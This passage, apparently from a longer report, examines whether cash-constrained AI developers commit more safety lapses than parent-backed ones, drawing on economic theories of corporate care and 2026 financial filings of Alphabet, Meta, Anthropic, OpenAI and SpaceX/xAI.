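# Does tight money make AI developers less safe? Comparing cash-rich and cash-constrained companies

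## What the comparison is and what it would have to show

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and they fund the work in different ways. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of large, highly profitable corporations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as stand-alone companies and have relied mostly on money from investors. All five have published some account of how they guard against harm from their systems. Typically, staff test a new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computers, and the company publishes the results in a safety report called a system card or model card. A written policy, called a safety framework, sets out the precautions that particular dangerous abilities require.

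These precautions take staff and computing time, and they can delay a finished model's release by days or weeks while competitors sell theirs. Developers have sometimes skipped or weakened them. A company short of money may do so sooner than a company with plenty, and comparing rich and poor developers looks like a way to find out.

### The five developers

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays for the combined laboratory, largely out of advertising profits. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also funds its AI work from advertising. These are the two parent-backed developers. They don't have to persuade outside investors before training their next models, but they do need the support of their parent companies' executives.

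OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still controls the business and held 26% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI raised about $6.6 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covered a further round that November.

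Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Private investors and large technology companies financed its growth. Amazon and Google both hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all.

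xAI is hard to place in either group. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and raised money from outside investors, so it began as an independent developer, like OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX has since renamed the business twice, most recently to SpaceXSI, but xAI is still the familiar name. The purchase gave xAI a parent company, but one that had lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX did not report an operating profit as a public company until October 2026, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

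### The hypothesis

The claim is that, all else being equal, a developer that is short of money has more safety lapses than one that is not. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what its ordinary-looking words mean.

A company is "short of money" here, or financially constrained, when it passes up spending it judges worthwhile because it cannot raise the money or can raise it only at a high price. This is different from losing money. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), but it had secured well over twice that sum in a single funding round in March. A company in that position may be unconstrained, or it may feel severely constrained if it doubts that investors will fund it again. A division of a rich company can also be constrained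 if its parent keeps it on a tight budget.

A safety lapse is a dated, documented event in which a developer broke or weakened a safety commitment or skipped a customary safety step, or in which its system caused or nearly caused harm. One example is releasing a model weeks before publishing its system card. General impressions that a company is careless do not count.

The claim is hard to test because it assumes all else is equal. Strictly, it compares one company with itself, such as OpenAI in a given month with easy access to capital and OpenAI in the same month without it, and nobody can observe both. The hypothesis therefore does not require parent-backed developers to have the better record. Google DeepMind could have the most lapses of the five developers and the hypothesis could still be true, if Google DeepMind would have had even more on a tighter budget.

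The hypothesis that tight money makes AI developers less safe often gets mixed up with a broader worry about competition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies on their safety practices, and one reason it gives in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is that "competitive pressures may reward profits over safety". That may well be true, but Alphabet faces competition as well as start-ups. The hypothesis about money requires that competitive pressure harms safety more at companies that are short of cash.

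### Why outsiders compare companies

The direct way to find out whether tight money makes developers less safe would be to attend the meetings where managers decide to shorten a test, or to read the minutes, but outsiders can seldom do either. The Future of Life Institute worked from public material and a questionnaire meant to fill gaps in it, on matters such as whistleblower protection. Its reviewers still found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's top executives. If outsiders cannot establish who holds that power, they are unlikely to learn why someone did or did not use it in a particular case.

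A company's stated reasons for cutting a safety test would not settle whether a shortage of money was the cause. The company has a strong incentive to cite its confidence in the model instead, and its managers may not know how much the budget influenced their decision.

Results are easier to see, because anyone can record when a model came out, whether it came with a system card, and how the wording of a safety framework changed. Financial information is improving too, since SpaceX and Anthropic are listed companies and must now file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. So outsiders compare the companies' finances with these results and look for a pattern.

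### How a comparison goes wrong, and one repair

This kind of reasoning is modelled on the natural experiment, in which outside events, not the people studied, decide who is exposed to a cause, so that groups can be compared almost as in a trial. In a famous example from Victorian London, two companies piped water to many of the same streets, and one of them had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. When cholera struck in 1854, the physician John Snow compared deaths among the two companies' customers. Neighbours had mostly had no say in which company served their house, so the two groups were alike in most respects except their water, and the large difference in deaths pointed to the water as the cause.

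If richer families had all chosen the cleaner supply, the comparison would have been much weaker, because their wealth could have protected them in other ways. Wealth would then have been a confounder. For AI developers, a confounder is a factor that affects both a company's finances and its safety conduct, and so can produce a false link between them.

In an invented example of the problem, Ample is a developer with a rich parent, and Lean is an independent developer whose founder left a big company because it moved too slowly. The founder's impatience is why Lean depends on outside capital and also why it rushes its releases. Lean is short of money in the first year, but at the start of the second, investors give it more than it can spend.

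| Safety lapses | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample (rich in both years) | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Lean (poor, then rich) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Gap between them | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After Lean got money, lapses rose by one at each company, perhaps because new models had become harder to test. The gap between the companies stayed at four because it came from the impatience of Lean's founder, who is still there. Someone who looked only at the first year, when Lean had three times as many lapses as the rich company, would wrongly blame poverty. It would also be a mistake to look only at Lean and conclude from the rise in lapses that wealth makes companies careless.

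The last column calculates a difference-in-differences, which is the change over time in the affected group minus the change in an unaffected one. Subtracting Lean's first year from its second removes the effect of anything constant about Lean, including its founder, and subtracting Ample's change removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole industry. The result is an estimate of the money's effect, which here is zero. If Lean had instead fallen from six lapses to five while Ample rose from two to three, the estimate would be minus two, suggesting that the new money prevented two lapses.

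The method assumes that, without the new money, Lean's lapses would have moved in step with Ample's. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can check it fully. It fails if something else that affects lapses changed at Lean at the same time. For example, investors might have insisted on a new chief executive, or might have invested because Lean was about to launch a large and risky product. The subtraction removes confounders that stay constant, but it doesn't remove changes like these, so we could mistake their effects for effects of the money.

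The small counts are also a problem. If lapses occur independently and at random around some average rate, the standard error of the estimate (the usual measure of how far luck alone could move it) is roughly the square root of the sum of all four counts. In the case where Lean improves, that is the square root of 2 + 3 + 6 + 5, or four, so an apparent benefit of two lapses can't be distinguished from no benefit.

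### Why these companies make only a rough natural experiment

The founders and owners of the five developers chose how to finance them, and the same people set the attitude to risk. OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit arm because they wanted to grow faster than a nonprofit could. Anthropic's founders left an established laboratory to start their own. Even the sharpest financial change in the group, the sale of xAI to SpaceX, was not an outside event, because Musk led both companies. Investors also choose to put money into companies that they expect to grow quickly, and a company that is growing quickly probably releases more products, with more chances for something to go wrong.

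Five companies is also a very small sample. Suppose money made no difference, and someone ranked the developers by their number of lapses. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so Google DeepMind and Meta would have the fewest lapses one time in ten by luck alone. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. A simple ranking of these five cannot meet that standard, even if it matches the hypothesis exactly.

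The developers also don't act independently of one another, as households in a good natural experiment more or less do. Google competes with Anthropic, owns a large stake in it and supplies some of its computing. Google's parent, Alphabet, also owns about 7% of SpaceX's main class of shares. Axios reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. One month's payment is more than the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI unit, including its social network, brought in during the first three months of 2026. So some of the money investors give Anthropic eases the finances of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the supposedly unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison is affected too.

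Safety conduct also spreads between developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Two of those companies are parent-backed and two are independent. If a cash-constrained developer drops a test to ship early and a cash-rich one then rushes to keep up, lapses rise at both. The gap between them shrinks, which can hide a real effect of money.

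### What a convincing result needs

The comparison needs a measure of financial constraint, which the most readily available figures do not provide. In late October 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and attributed its reported $80 billion loss to an accounting effect of its rising share price. Three weeks later Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, described shareholders waiting for a business that "doesn't need constant capital infusions". Both can be right, because a company can have ample liquidity (cash, short-term investments and credit that it can use now) and still depend on investors for the years ahead, particularly when, as Mowshowitz also notes, it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing. If a developer belongs to a larger company, it also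 has to share cash with other businesses. The $51.3 billion in cash that SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists for the end of September has to fund rockets and satellites as well as AI. The best evidence of constraint would be a record of things a developer wanted to buy and did not, which outsiders rarely get.

A fair comparison of lapses has to account for the number of releases, since ten lapses in fifty releases is a better record than five in ten. The number of users probably matters too. Lapses also vary in severity, from a late document to real injury. Differences in openness are harder to correct for, because a company that investigates its own failures and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that keeps quiet. These differences are large. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and xAI a D. Promises also distort the count, because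 a company that makes more of them has more opportunities to break them.

The comparison also has to rule out other possible causes of safety lapses. Comparing one company before and after a change in its finances can rule out some of them, if the change came from outside the company and nothing else important changed at the same time. Timing matters because a lapse may itself cause a cash shortage, if the resulting scandal drives away customers and investors. If shortages cause lapses, the shortage should come first, and lapses should become rarer once it ends.

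The kind of precaution a company drops also helps show whether money is the reason. Hiring outside testers costs money and holding back a finished model loses sales, but keeping a sentence in a safety framework costs almost nothing until it blocks a release. A company that drops precautions to save cash should drop the expensive ones first. If cash-constrained developers mostly drop the cheap ones, or if cash-rich developers drop the same precautions at the same time, a shortage of money is probably not the reason.

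## Why a shortage of money could weaken safety, and why plenty could too

Long before AI developers existed, economists studied how money affects the care a company takes, mostly in manufacturers, polluters and oil companies. Some of their arguments support the hypothesis that tight money makes developers less safe, while others suggest that rich companies will be less careful. The arguments are easiest to compare if we start with a single decision, whether to buy one safety test, and change one thing at a time.

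### A rule for buying a safety test

Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 3%, and the accident would cost the developer $1 billion. Lowering the risk by two percentage points reduces expected losses by $20 million, twice the price of the test, so a developer with plenty of money buys it.

A developer that is short of money has two reasons to see the same test differently. It may not survive long enough to have the accident. If it goes bust first for some other reason, its owners have already lost everything, and avoiding the accident is worth nothing to them. They therefore multiply the $20 million by the probability of survival. The $10 million also has other uses. A company that cannot raise more has to give up something else to pay for the test, perhaps a sales team that would have brought in $1.50 for every dollar it cost, and then the real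 price of the test is $15 million. So the developer buys the test if

survival probability × expected loss avoided > cost × value of a dollar inside the firm

With a 60% chance of survival and a dollar worth $1.50 inside the firm, the developer weighs an expected benefit of $12 million against an effective cost of $15 million and declines. Neither problem alone would have changed its decision. With the same chance of survival but easy access to cash, the cost would fall to $10 million and it would buy. If it were short of cash but sure to survive, the expected benefit would rise to $20 million and it would also buy.

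The rule is a simplification. Nobody knows the odds of an accident with a new AI system this precisely, and some managers would refuse to release an untested model however much money was at stake. The rule also counts only the developer's own losses, so it includes harm to other people only to the extent that the developer pays for it.

An extra dollar is worth more to a company when it is harder to get another one. Bolton, Chen and Wang's *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management* models a company that pays a substantial fee whenever it raises outside money. An extra dollar is worth about $1 to this company when it has plenty of cash, and about $1.70 when it runs out. If the company can't raise money at all and has to close when its cash is gone, an extra dollar at that point is worth around $30. But companies can save before they run short, so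 in the simulations where the company could still raise money, an extra dollar was worth barely more than $1 on average.

Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, fitted a different model to data on real companies and estimated that an extra dollar of cash was worth about $1.02 on average. They thought the much higher averages in some earlier work implausible, because a company that can raise money has no reason to value a dollar at more than a dollar plus the cost of raising it, typically about four cents. The $1.50 in the example therefore describes a company close to running out of cash, and a company that is losing money may still be far from that point. At $1.02, the developer would buy the test unless its own chance of survival fell below 51%. For most companies that can still sell shares, doubts about survival should therefore weaken safety more than the price of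 the test does.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed how debt can make a company's promise of high quality less believable. A company with a good reputation can profit by quietly lowering quality, because customers keep paying the old price until they find out. Normally the damage to its reputation costs more than it saved. But if the company defaults on its debts, its lenders bear the loss of future customers instead of its shareholders. The more likely default is, the less shareholders have to lose by cutting quality today.

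*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011), a study of airlines, describes a cut in product quality as an "involuntary loan" from customers. The company keeps the money it saved, hopes business picks up before anyone notices, and rebuilds its reputation afterwards if it survives.

Safety testing fits this argument well. A customer can tell within a day whether an AI model writes good code, but may never learn which tests the developer skipped. A developer short of money would therefore have more reason to cut testing than coding ability.

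Maksimovic and Titman also found, however, that debt can strengthen a company's promise of quality if its assets would sell for a high price when it closed down. Owners with no debts could cut quality, use up the company's good name and then sell the buildings and machines. If the company has borrowed, lenders have first claim on the proceeds, so this plan is less attractive. This might apply to an AI developer that owns a large stock of chips and data centres, but probably not to one that rents them.

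The kind of outside money matters too, as Noe, Rebello and Rietz pointed out in *Product Market Efficiency* (2012). Suppose that skipping a test gains a company $10 million this year and costs it $8 million in later years. An owner who has financed the company alone comes out $2 million ahead by skipping it. Now suppose that outsiders have financed part of the company in return for half of this year's profit and nothing afterwards. The owner gets only $5 million of the gain but bears the whole $8 million loss, and so keeps the test. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people played owners, investors and customers, and the owners chose high quality more often under short-term finance.

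Investors in AI start-ups mostly hold shares with no end date, which don't have this effect. An outsider with half the shares takes half the gain and half the later loss, and the owner, comparing $5 million with $4 million, still skips the test. Relying on outside capital is therefore not enough by itself to make a developer cut hidden quality. In this line of theory, the danger arises when the company might not survive, or when its financing lets the owners take the gain and leave the loss to someone else.

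### Harm that a company could never pay for

In Maksimovic and Titman's model, customers eventually notice bad quality and leave, but the victims of an accident may not be customers and may have to sue. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) asked what happens when the company that harmed them can't pay. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. One of his examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant it would never have built if it had to pay for the whole loss.

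Shavell's argument caps the loss in the buying rule at what the developer owns. If the $1 billion consists of damages to victims and the developer has only $400 million, the test saves it 2% of $400 million, or $8 million, which is less than the price. The developer therefore declines the test, even if it is otherwise certain to survive and has no better use for the cash. Shavell proved that companies with very few assets take no care, and that above some level care rises steadily with assets.

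This result holds under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it fell short of a reasonable standard of care, which gives it a stronger incentive to meet that standard. If a court would treat the $10 million test as part of the standard, a developer that buys the test owes nothing after an accident. A developer that skips it faces a 5% chance of losing $400 million, an expected cost of $20 million, so it buys the test. Even so, Shavell found that companies with small enough assets are careless under either rule.

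Shavell assumed that taking care requires effort or time, not cash. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that this assumption matters. Money a company spends on a test is no longer there for victims to claim, so if an accident bankrupts the company, the victims have in effect paid for the test. This lowers the test's effective cost to a company with few assets, but only slightly if accidents are rare.

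On this argument, a developer's wealth protects people only from accidents of a certain size. A large independent developer could pay for most ordinary lawsuits, so the limit on what it can pay rarely affects its decisions about small harms. A catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars would exceed what even Alphabet could pay, which weakens the incentive to be careful for rich and poor developers alike. Wealth should make a difference for harms in between, which would ruin a stand-alone company but not a giant one. The giant should then have the stronger incentive to be careful, but it can lose that incentive if it puts its risky work in a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

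A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Governments can require companies to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can make companies more careful but may also shut out some with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can observe how careful the company is, which may be difficult with AI.

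### Gambling to stay alive

A company near failure may cut safety to save money, but it may also want the risk itself. Golbe (1981) explained why in *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior*. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so once their shares are nearly worthless, a bigger gamble increases their possible gains but barely increases their possible losses.

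Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and has assets worth $80 million. If it closes today, the lenders take everything. But it can also make a bet that will leave it with either $140 million or $20 million, with equal chances. The average is still $80 million, but shareholders now have a 50% chance of $40 million instead of nothing. They would want the bet even if the chance of winning were only one in four. The company's assets would then be worth only $50 million on average, but shareholders would gain an average of $10 million while lenders lost an average of $40 million.

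An AI developer that is running out of money might gamble by launching an unfinished model in the hope of impressing investors. The buying rule understates this temptation because it treats the chance of survival as fixed. If surviving would make the developer worth $10 billion, each percentage point added to its chance of survival is worth $100 million to its owners, five times what the $10 million test saves. An early launch that improved that chance even slightly would be worth more to them than the test.

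Not every company short of cash behaves like this. The company in Bolton and colleagues' model becomes more cautious as its cash runs down, because running out would destroy its valuable future. It cuts investment and, if closure looms, sells equipment at a rate of over 60% a year. Golbe's shareholders, by contrast, have almost nothing left to protect, so a company might well be cautious for most of a cash squeeze and reckless only at the end. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) reports that troubled banks mostly reduced their risks. But financial caution may still make a developer less safe, because one that cuts every expense whose benefits lie years ahead will probably cut some of its safety research too.

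### Why the richer company might take less care

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave the classic argument that plenty of cash makes managers undisciplined. Managers like their companies to grow, even when the growth doesn't pay, because running a larger company brings more power and usually a higher salary. A company that can fund itself doesn't have to explain its plans to outside investors or lenders, who could refuse it money or demand a high price. The problem is the cash left over after a company has funded every worthwhile project. Jensen called this "free cash flow", a narrower meaning than the usual one of cash from operations minus capital spending.

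Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold during the 1970s, and by the early 1980s the industry had too much capacity and plenty of cash, with cash flows of $48.5 billion at the ten largest companies in 1984. Managers kept exploring, although some estimates valued what they found at 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment, and these and similar purchases were among the least successful of the decade. Jensen contrasted such companies with fast-growing ones that have good projects but no spare cash, and so must regularly return to investors, who assess them each time. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised money repeatedly, resemble the fast-growing companies.

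Jensen was writing about waste, and applying the argument to accidents takes another step. Managers who don't need approval for an unprofitable project may not need it for a dangerous one either. But they also have money for a large safety team that investors would never have funded. If managers treat money as cheap, the buying rule implies that they will buy more tests. Jensen's argument therefore implies that the rich company is less safe only if freedom from scrutiny leads managers to ignore the possible loss. Investors' scrutiny also helps only if they ask about safety, and they may be more concerned about launch delays.

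Customers give a young company another reason to be careful. If it sells a single product to hospitals and banks that could switch to a competitor, a safety failure could cost it far more than the immediate damage. Suppose the failure would cost the cash-constrained developer $3 billion in lost customers, instead of the $1 billion loss assumed before. Two per cent of $3 billion is $60 million, and a 60% chance of survival reduces that to $36 million. The test really costs the developer $15 million, well below that figure, so it buys the test. Any loss above $1.25 billion would be enough to justify the purchase. A company with a large advertising business might lose some AI customers after the same failure and carry on.

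How much this protects anyone depends on how much reputation the company has to lose. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* found that when lenders face enough bad risks, reputation does little to restrain borrowers with short histories until they have built up a good record. A new AI developer may be in a similar position with its customers. A developer backed by a parent company does not always have less at stake, since a scandal over an AI model could turn people against the parent's other products. If the harm falls on people who aren't customers, the customers may not leave at all.

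### Precautions that cost time and computing power

The delay a safety test causes often costs more than the test itself. If the $10 million test also holds up a finished model for three weeks, and each week costs the developer $5 million in lost profit, the full cost is $25 million. That is more than the $20 million the test saves, so the developer with plenty of money declines too. For the constrained developer, which counts each dollar as $1.50, the cost is $37.5 million. Even the constrained developer that stood to lose $3 billion of business, and so valued the test at $36 million, would narrowly decide against it.

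Wealth can make delay more expensive, because a company with a huge number of users may lose more from each week of waiting than a small one does. A close rival gives both rich and poor companies more to lose by waiting. Computing power can also be scarce at a rich developer, because new data centres take a long time to build. If every chip is already busy, an hour of testing displaces an hour of training a new model or serving customers, and the company gives up whatever that hour would have earned.

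A rich developer can still shorten the delay somewhat by hiring more testers and running more tests side by side, but it can't fit three weeks of careful observation into an afternoon.

### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about which precautions a developer will neglect and what will happen if it suddenly receives a lot of money.

| Account | Where lapses should appear | After a large inflow of money |
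|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | Costly precautions, such as outside testing | Costly precautions return quickly |
| Doubtful survival (Maksimovic and Titman) | Precautions that customers can't see | Hidden precautions return once the company's future looks secure |
| Too few assets to pay for harm (Shavell) | Large harms to outsiders, with little insurance | Care improves, but only against harms the company could now pay for |
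| Gambling near failure (Golbe) | Bold, early launches by companies about to run out | The rush stops |
| Undisciplined spending (Jensen) | Companies that never have to raise money | Lapses increase |
| Dependence on customers' trust | Companies whose customers don't notice or can't leave | Little change while the same customers matter |
| Cost of time and computing power | Slow or computing-heavy precautions, at rich and poor companies | Little change |

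A developer with two years' cash in the bank but no clear route to profit would help distinguish between two explanations. If a shortage of cash makes developers careless, this one should still be paying for safety tests, but if Maksimovic and Titman are right, it may already have started to drop the tests that outsiders can't see.

How careful a developer is in the weeks before a funding round should also help show which explanation is right. If investors' scrutiny keeps companies careful, to extend Jensen's argument, an independent developer should be most careful then, across all its products. If companies are careful because they need customers' trust, the funding round should make little difference, and the developer should be more careful with what it sells to banks than with a free consumer app. A developer that is gambling for survival should be least careful in those weeks.

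## Which developers are short of money

The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 don't clearly divide the five developers into cash-rich and cash-constrained companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have rich parents, but both parents spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Anthropic, which would seem to belong with OpenAI and xAI in the cash-constrained group, had $146.6 billion available.

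Figures are for July to September 2026 unless the table gives another date. A dash means the table gives no figure. Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX file accounts with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks to journalists.

| Company | Profit or loss | Free cash flow | Liquidity, end of September | Money raised in 2026 |
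|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net profit $26.2bn; operating profit $40.6bn (filed) | −$9.1bn (filed) | – | $28.7bn of notes and $12.4bn of shares, July to September (filed) |
| Meta | Net profit $9.86bn; operating profit $13.0bn (filed) | −$2.12bn (filed) | – | – |
| Anthropic | Net loss $23.3bn; operating loss $567m (filed) | Operations brought in $3.9bn before capital spending, January to June (filed) | $146.6bn (filed) | Over $90bn, January to May (press); about $93.5bn from November's listing (announced) |
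| OpenAI | Operating loss about $13.5bn (leaked) | About −$45bn expected for all of 2026 (leaked) | Not published | $122bn in March (announced); $20bn round still open in December (leaked) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Net profit $4.4bn; operating profit $2.8bn (filed) | Capital spending alone was $19.6bn (filed) | $51.3bn, cash only (filed) | $75bn from June's listing (filed) |

### Why net profit misleads

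Most of Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was not cash spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its share price then triples, the shares it has promised are worth about $3 billion, and it records the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it has paid out no money.

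Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million over six months, though its operations brought in more cash than they used. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by early June, according to Fortune (2026). A company whose shares are rising that fast can usually raise money easily, so the loss was closer to a sign of plenty than of shortage.

Even an operating loss can include large charges that use no cash. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) traces the change to two items in the company's filing: $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation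 charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Meta's net profit, by contrast, overstates how well its business did. It more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only because tax had taken 87% of pre-tax profit in the same quarter of 2025. Operating profit fell by 37%, as costs grew by 68% and revenue by 26%, according to Meta (2026). Alphabet's net profit also depends on changes in the value of its shares in other companies, which added $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and subtracted $8.7 billion a year later.

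Operating results avoid most of these distortions. Alphabet has the strongest, followed by Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, with a wide gap between the last two. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and The Information. That loss includes pay in shares, so OpenAI probably lost less than that in cash.

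### Why negative free cash flow can be a choice

Free cash flow gives a different order, with Alphabet behind Meta and probably behind Anthropic. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, noted that its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row.

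But Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from notes and new shares in the same three months, more than four times its shortfall. It had announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The shortfall was only about 7% of Alphabet's revenue, and Meta's was about 3%. OpenAI expects a shortfall of $45 billion in a year when it takes in about $35 billion.

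Alphabet is still very rich, but its deficit makes it a poorer example of Jensen's undisciplined company than it was. Its free cash flow fell from roughly $73 billion in the year ending September 2025 to $19.7 billion the year after. It bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, and it now sells shares and notes to outsiders, who can refuse to buy.

### The AI business inside SpaceX

xAI no longer publishes accounts of its own. The nearest substitute is SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes the social network X. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its listing in June 2026, shows that the segment lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX's satellite internet business was profitable, but it earned only $4.4 billion and $1.2 billion in those periods, too little to cover the AI losses.

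Building data centres cost even more. The AI segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and the company had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Two more quarters like that would have used up its cash. The June listing brought in $75 billion, not counting any extra shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

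By the third quarter the AI segment may have stopped losing money. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which satellite internet earned $2.37 billion, according to Gerut. If SpaceX has no large costs outside its three segments, rockets and AI together earned about $0.4 billion. Based on figures in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the AI segment's revenue rose by $6.7 billion from a year earlier and its costs by $4.6 billion, an improvement of $2.1 billion. The segment lost an average of $1.6 billion a quarter in 2025, so that improvement would leave it with a small profit.

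SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting data centres to other developers, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report. xAI's chatbot, Grok, may therefore still not cover its costs. SpaceX's spending is also still accelerating, and the company expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*. At that rate, the cash that SpaceX had at the end of September would cover little more than one quarter. Revenue and borrowing will pay for some of the spending, but SpaceX may need to raise money from investors again sooner than Anthropic, even though SpaceX has an operating profit and Anthropic has an operating loss.

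### How much OpenAI has left

OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, the most important figure for judging whether it is short of money. A rough estimate, leaving out whatever cash it held in January, depends on how much investors have paid of the $122 billion they promised in March. If they have paid all of it, OpenAI would have $77 billion left after a full year's burn of $45 billion. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, so that would last almost two years. But investors often pay for very large rounds in instalments. If they have paid only half, about $16 billion would be left, which would last less than five months.

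OpenAI's cash burn is growing faster than the company planned. Dina reported that the $45 billion was about 80% more than OpenAI had forecast, and that spending sped up in the second half of the year. In July OpenAI showed investors a projection of negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. It will therefore have to keep raising money even if it has enough cash now.

OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company sought $30 billion in September at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. After weak demand it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and in early December it was still trying to close the round. The $11 billion that Deutscher reported in November, also at $1.25 trillion, was probably part of this round. Investors complained that the company's finances were opaque and that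 it was burning cash too fast. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

It's less clear that OpenAI can't get the money. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys only 1.6% of the company. If investors would buy at half that valuation, OpenAI could raise the same sum by selling 3.2%. Its owners may be holding out for a better price. OpenAI's spending was also still rising, which would be unlikely if it were giving up projects for lack of money.

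Anthropic raised money more easily in the same market. Accounts differ on how much its November listing brought in. Landymore gave $81 billion and Dina more than $100 billion, while Anthropic's announcement implies about $93.5 billion. The lowest figure probably leaves out the extra shares, usually 15% of an offering, that banks can sell when demand is strong. Even $81 billion would have increased Anthropic's liquidity by more than half.

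### The dispute over measuring constraint

Economists have argued for decades about how to tell when a company is financially constrained. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) proposed looking at how a company's investment responds to changes in its cash flow. If a company can easily raise money, its investment should depend on the quality of its opportunities, regardless of what its operations earned that year. If it can't, it has to wait for its own cash, so its investment will rise and fall with its cash flow.

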